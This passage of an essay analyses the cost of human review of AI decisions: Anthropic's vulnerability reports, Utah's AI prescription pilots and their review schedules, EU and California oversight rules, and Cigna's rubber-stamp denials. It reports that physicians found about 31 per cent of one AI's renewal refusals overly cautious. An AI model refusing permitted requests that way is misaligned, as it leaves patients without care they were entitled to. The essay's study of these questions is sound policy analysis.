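*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. On either count, more than 85 per cent of the reported flaws remain unfixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but Anthropic's own figures also show a low repair rate.

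Repairs seem to go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers Anthropic's work on its own systems, where it can assign staff to repairs and doesn't have to persuade volunteers. Many of those issues may have been minor. KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. This suggests that checking findings first makes repair more likely, though such a small project can also choose easier targets.

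AI can also do part of the repair. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), the scanner's reports include proposed fixes. A maintainer who receives a proposed fix has less code to write but must review the fix as well as the report.

Maintainers will soon have less time for both jobs. Anthropic currently gives them 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the change takes effect in 2027 and that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Delay is therefore riskier than it used to be, and prompt review is becoming more valuable just as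 reviewers are falling behind.

### When review stops being stagnant

If a report of a flaw includes an input that crashes the program, a computer can run the program on that input and record the crash. Somebody who knows how people use the program still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the crash and how much harm that would do. In one analysis that KIberblick mentions, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

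Review therefore stops being a stagnant activity when people can state precisely what counts as correct and a computer can check for it. The statement must also be much quicker to read than the work, or apply to many pieces of work. The Riemann hypothesis meets these conditions because its statement is short, and the 123 libraries meet them because they share a requirement. For a translation or a mammogram, nobody can write a test of correctness that a computer could apply to the text or image alone.

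For many decisions, a program can do part of the checking. The insurer could have a program confirm that a water-damage payment is within the policy's limit and that the customer was covered on the day of the damage. If that saved the reviewer one minute out of three, he or she would still spend the other two judging whether the pipe burst suddenly or had been leaking for months. After five years those two minutes would cost $2.32, and review would still make up 96 per cent of the cost of the decision.

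## Rules that fix how much is reviewed

In most of the cases so far, the organisation that paid for review also decided how much to do. A law or regulator can set that amount instead. This may remove the pressure to cut review, or may shift it to something the rule doesn't fix, such as the time a reviewer spends on each decision.

### Utah's pilot for prescription renewals

Utah has tried setting the amount of review in advance. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months, to learn whether the rule needs changing. State and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

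The first prescribing pilot went to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove who they are, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician, and it cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets how many prescription renewals physicians review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

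The office has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own prescriptions checked in advance before it can move to the next step, and the office must approve the move. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, the change raised the minimum from 250 advance checks to at least 2,250.

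Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that patients paid $4 per renewal, which Doctronic said covered identity checks and fetching medical records. Doctronic's undated page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, describes renewals as free. On either account, patients were not paying for the physician's review. If a review took four minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour, it would cost $10. If the $4 were the AI-side cost, review would make up 71 per cent of the total cost while physicians checked every renewal, and 11 to 20 per cent once they checked only 5 to 10 per cent of them.

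### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. The AI declined renewal in the other 28 per cent of cases, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those refusals overly cautious.

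Out of 100 requests, the first physician questioned between six and seven renewals, and physicians judged about nine refusals unnecessary. In their opinion, the AI was too cautious more often than too lenient. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests.

The method used to calculate the 97 per cent agreement rate favoured the AI. Only cases in which the first physician disagreed with the AI got a second opinion, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

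The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with physicians approving every renewal, so the schedule had not yet reduced review.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board.

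### A schedule for new prescriptions

In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. The AI uses a face scan and a questionnaire to choose from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how physicians will review the prescriptions. Two physicians must separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case after the prescription is issued, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

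ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample of unstated size in the last. The state's account agrees with Nolla's on the two physicians and the 10 per cent minimum, so their version is more likely to be right. The two kinds of sample lead to very different amounts of review as volume grows.

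The table assumes one prescription per patient, two physicians in the first stage, $10 per review and an AI-side cost of $4, which is Doctronic's fee. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks, which leaves 40 weeks of the one-year pilot for the third. In the weekly version, a physician checks 20 prescriptions in each of those 40 weeks. All figures are cumulative and leave out the extra reviews of side effects and referrals.

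| Prescriptions | Coverage, 10% sample | Review cost per prescription | Review share | Coverage, 20 a week | Review cost per prescription | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | $20.00 | 83% | 100% | $20.00 | 83% |
| 500 | 100% | $12.00 | 75% | 100% | $12.00 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% | $1.55 | 28% | 13% | $1.40 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10.5% | $1.06 | 21% | 1.3% | $0.14 | 3% |

Under either rule, the review share falls by design as volume grows, even though the physician's pay and the time per review stay the same. With a 10 per cent sample, each further prescription still adds a dollar of review on average, so the review bill keeps growing. With 20 checks a week, the bill stops depending on volume. (A hundred thousand acne prescriptions in one state in one year is a very optimistic figure, so the third row is the more realistic end of the table.)

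Cheaper AI would still increase review's share of the cost. If the AI-side cost fell to 40 cents, review at 100,000 prescriptions would make up 73 per cent of the cost with the 10 per cent sample and 26 per cent with the weekly sample. Nolla could not drop reviews in response, because it needs the state's permission to operate and the state sets the minimum.

The early reviews are expensive for what they prevent. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations. If physicians are right whenever they disagree, a $10 review pays for itself only if each corrected prescription avoids a loss of at least $250, which seems high for an acne cream. But nobody can be confident in the 96 per cent figure until physicians have checked a good number of cases, as they do in the first two stages.

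To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A hundred cases are rather few for this test, because a system with a long-run agreement rate of only 93 per cent would still have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent. Over 500 cases, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

Utah also requires a return to physician review of every prescription after a severe adverse event. At the volume in the last row, this would raise physicians' review time from about 17 hours a week to 166, so Nolla would have to keep several physicians on call or stop issuing most prescriptions. Participants must also insure themselves against harm from the AI's decisions or show that they can cover it, and patients keep their right to sue. Catalini and colleagues recommend this kind of liability because it gives a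 firm its own reason to check decisions, including the 90 per cent of cases the sample leaves out.

### Rules that require a person but set no schedule

Most laws on human review are less specific. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, not relying on them too much, and overriding or stopping them. A separate article requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

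Neither article requires a person to look at every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU planned to apply Article 14 from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

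Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

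Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified professional makes the decision. An AI system may help but cannot make the decision. The law does not require the same review before an insurer approves care.

These rules require very different amounts of review. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example, with 100,000 water-damage claims a year, let its AI system decide them all and used people only where such a rule required it. If 2 per cent of customers asked for a human, reviewers would need 100 hours a year at three minutes a claim, instead of the 5,000 needed to review every claim. If people had to review every refusal and the insurer refused 10 per cent of claims, they would need 500 hours. In both cases the hours still grow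 in proportion to the number of claims, as they do with Utah's 10 per cent sample.

A rule that requires review only of refusals also changes which decisions are worth making. If a physician's review costs $10, a health insurer saves $4 by paying a $6 claim instead of refusing it. A rule that requires review only on request has a less welcome side effect, because a company saves money if few customers know they can ask.

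### What the EU expected oversight to cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The study behind it used the standard cost model, a method governments use to calculate the cost of paperwork. Analysts estimate the hours a task takes and multiply them by an hourly labour cost, which was €32 in this study.

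At that rate, the estimated amount would pay for about 160 to 250 hours a year, or three to five hours a week. This is plausible for someone who monitors a system, looks into complaints and checks a sample. If people have to review individual decisions at three minutes each, those hours cover only about 3,100 to 5,000 decisions. The insurer's 100,000 claims would take at least 20 times as long.

The estimate is a cost per system, so the cost per decision falls as the number of decisions rises. An employer that screens a thousand applicants would pay €5 to €8 for each, and one that screens a million would pay less than a cent for each. The Commission noted that the cost would depend on how organisations used their systems, but a single range cannot show how much it depends on volume. If courts or regulators later interpret effective oversight as requiring someone to read each case, the estimate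 will be far too low for the largest users.

### The argument for a common minimum

Each claim assessment costs the specialist company $3.57, while a rival that skips review produces one for nine cents. If the law required both to spend three minutes reviewing every file, the rival's cost would also be about $3.57. Neither company could gain customers by skipping review, and customers would pay the extra cost whichever company they chose. A company that wants to review carefully therefore has a reason to welcome such a law.

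The protection covers only the minimum amount of review. If the law required a 10 per cent sample, the rival's assessments would cost about 44 cents each, and those of a company that reviewed every file would still cost eight times as much. A common minimum also doesn't help with decisions that are worth less than their review, such as the 50-cent pipe checks.

Competitors may also face different laws. The AI Act covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a rival cannot escape it just by moving abroad. But a European company selling in Brazil or India may compete with firms that have no such duty. Similar laws can also diverge. Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases, although people can still ask for human intervention.

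Prescribing is easier to protect because the patient and the pharmacy are in Utah and the state grants the permission. Even so, Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle points to similar regulatory relief programmes in Texas and Wyoming. A state that wanted to attract such companies could offer a shorter review schedule, though no state appears to have done so yet.

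Another objection is that companies will lobby to loosen the rule. A common minimum may make this easier, because firms that used to compete over review would all save money if the requirement were removed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, and the Commission proposed a delay that November. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the letter may have made little difference. In Utah, the one known change to Doctronic's review schedule made it stricter. Doctors there are organised and have a seat on the licensing board, advantages that people whose job applications an AI system rejects usually lack.

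### Review in form only

A company can also technically obey the rule by having people approve decisions they have barely looked at. The best-documented example is Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna used software called PxDx to check whether it covered the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to deny, and doctors could sign off on denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

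At just over a second each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours and cost $15,000 at $150 an hour. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours and cost $3 million. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the patients had already been treated. Those points affect how much harm the denials did, but they do not explain how a doctor could have considered a patient's records so quickly.

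A count of human reviews would have shown that Cigna reviewed 100 per cent of these denials, much as the software company's figures included approvals without comment. California's later law might not change this, because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances but sets no minimum time, and a regulator can only check compliance by inspecting the insurer's records. A 1.2-second review costs five cents, so the insurer no longer has a reason to pay a $6 claim instead of refusing it.

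European data protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that a company cannot avoid the rule with a token review, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice. A person who nearly always follows the machine may therefore not count as a reviewer. But a careful reviewer will also agree most of the time with an AI that is usually right, so agreement alone cannot prove that a review was token.

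Utah's schedule has a similar weakness. A company moves to cheaper review when its physicians agree with its AI often enough, and physicians who approve everything unread will agree with it every time. Doctronic's physicians do not seem to have done this, since they questioned 9 per cent of the AI's renewals and criticised many of its refusals. But Doctronic had no competitor's price to match and was under close public scrutiny. The state requires independent auditors to examine the decision logs. It could also have them add some deliberately unsuitable prescriptions to those under review, like the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose, and count how many the physicians stop.
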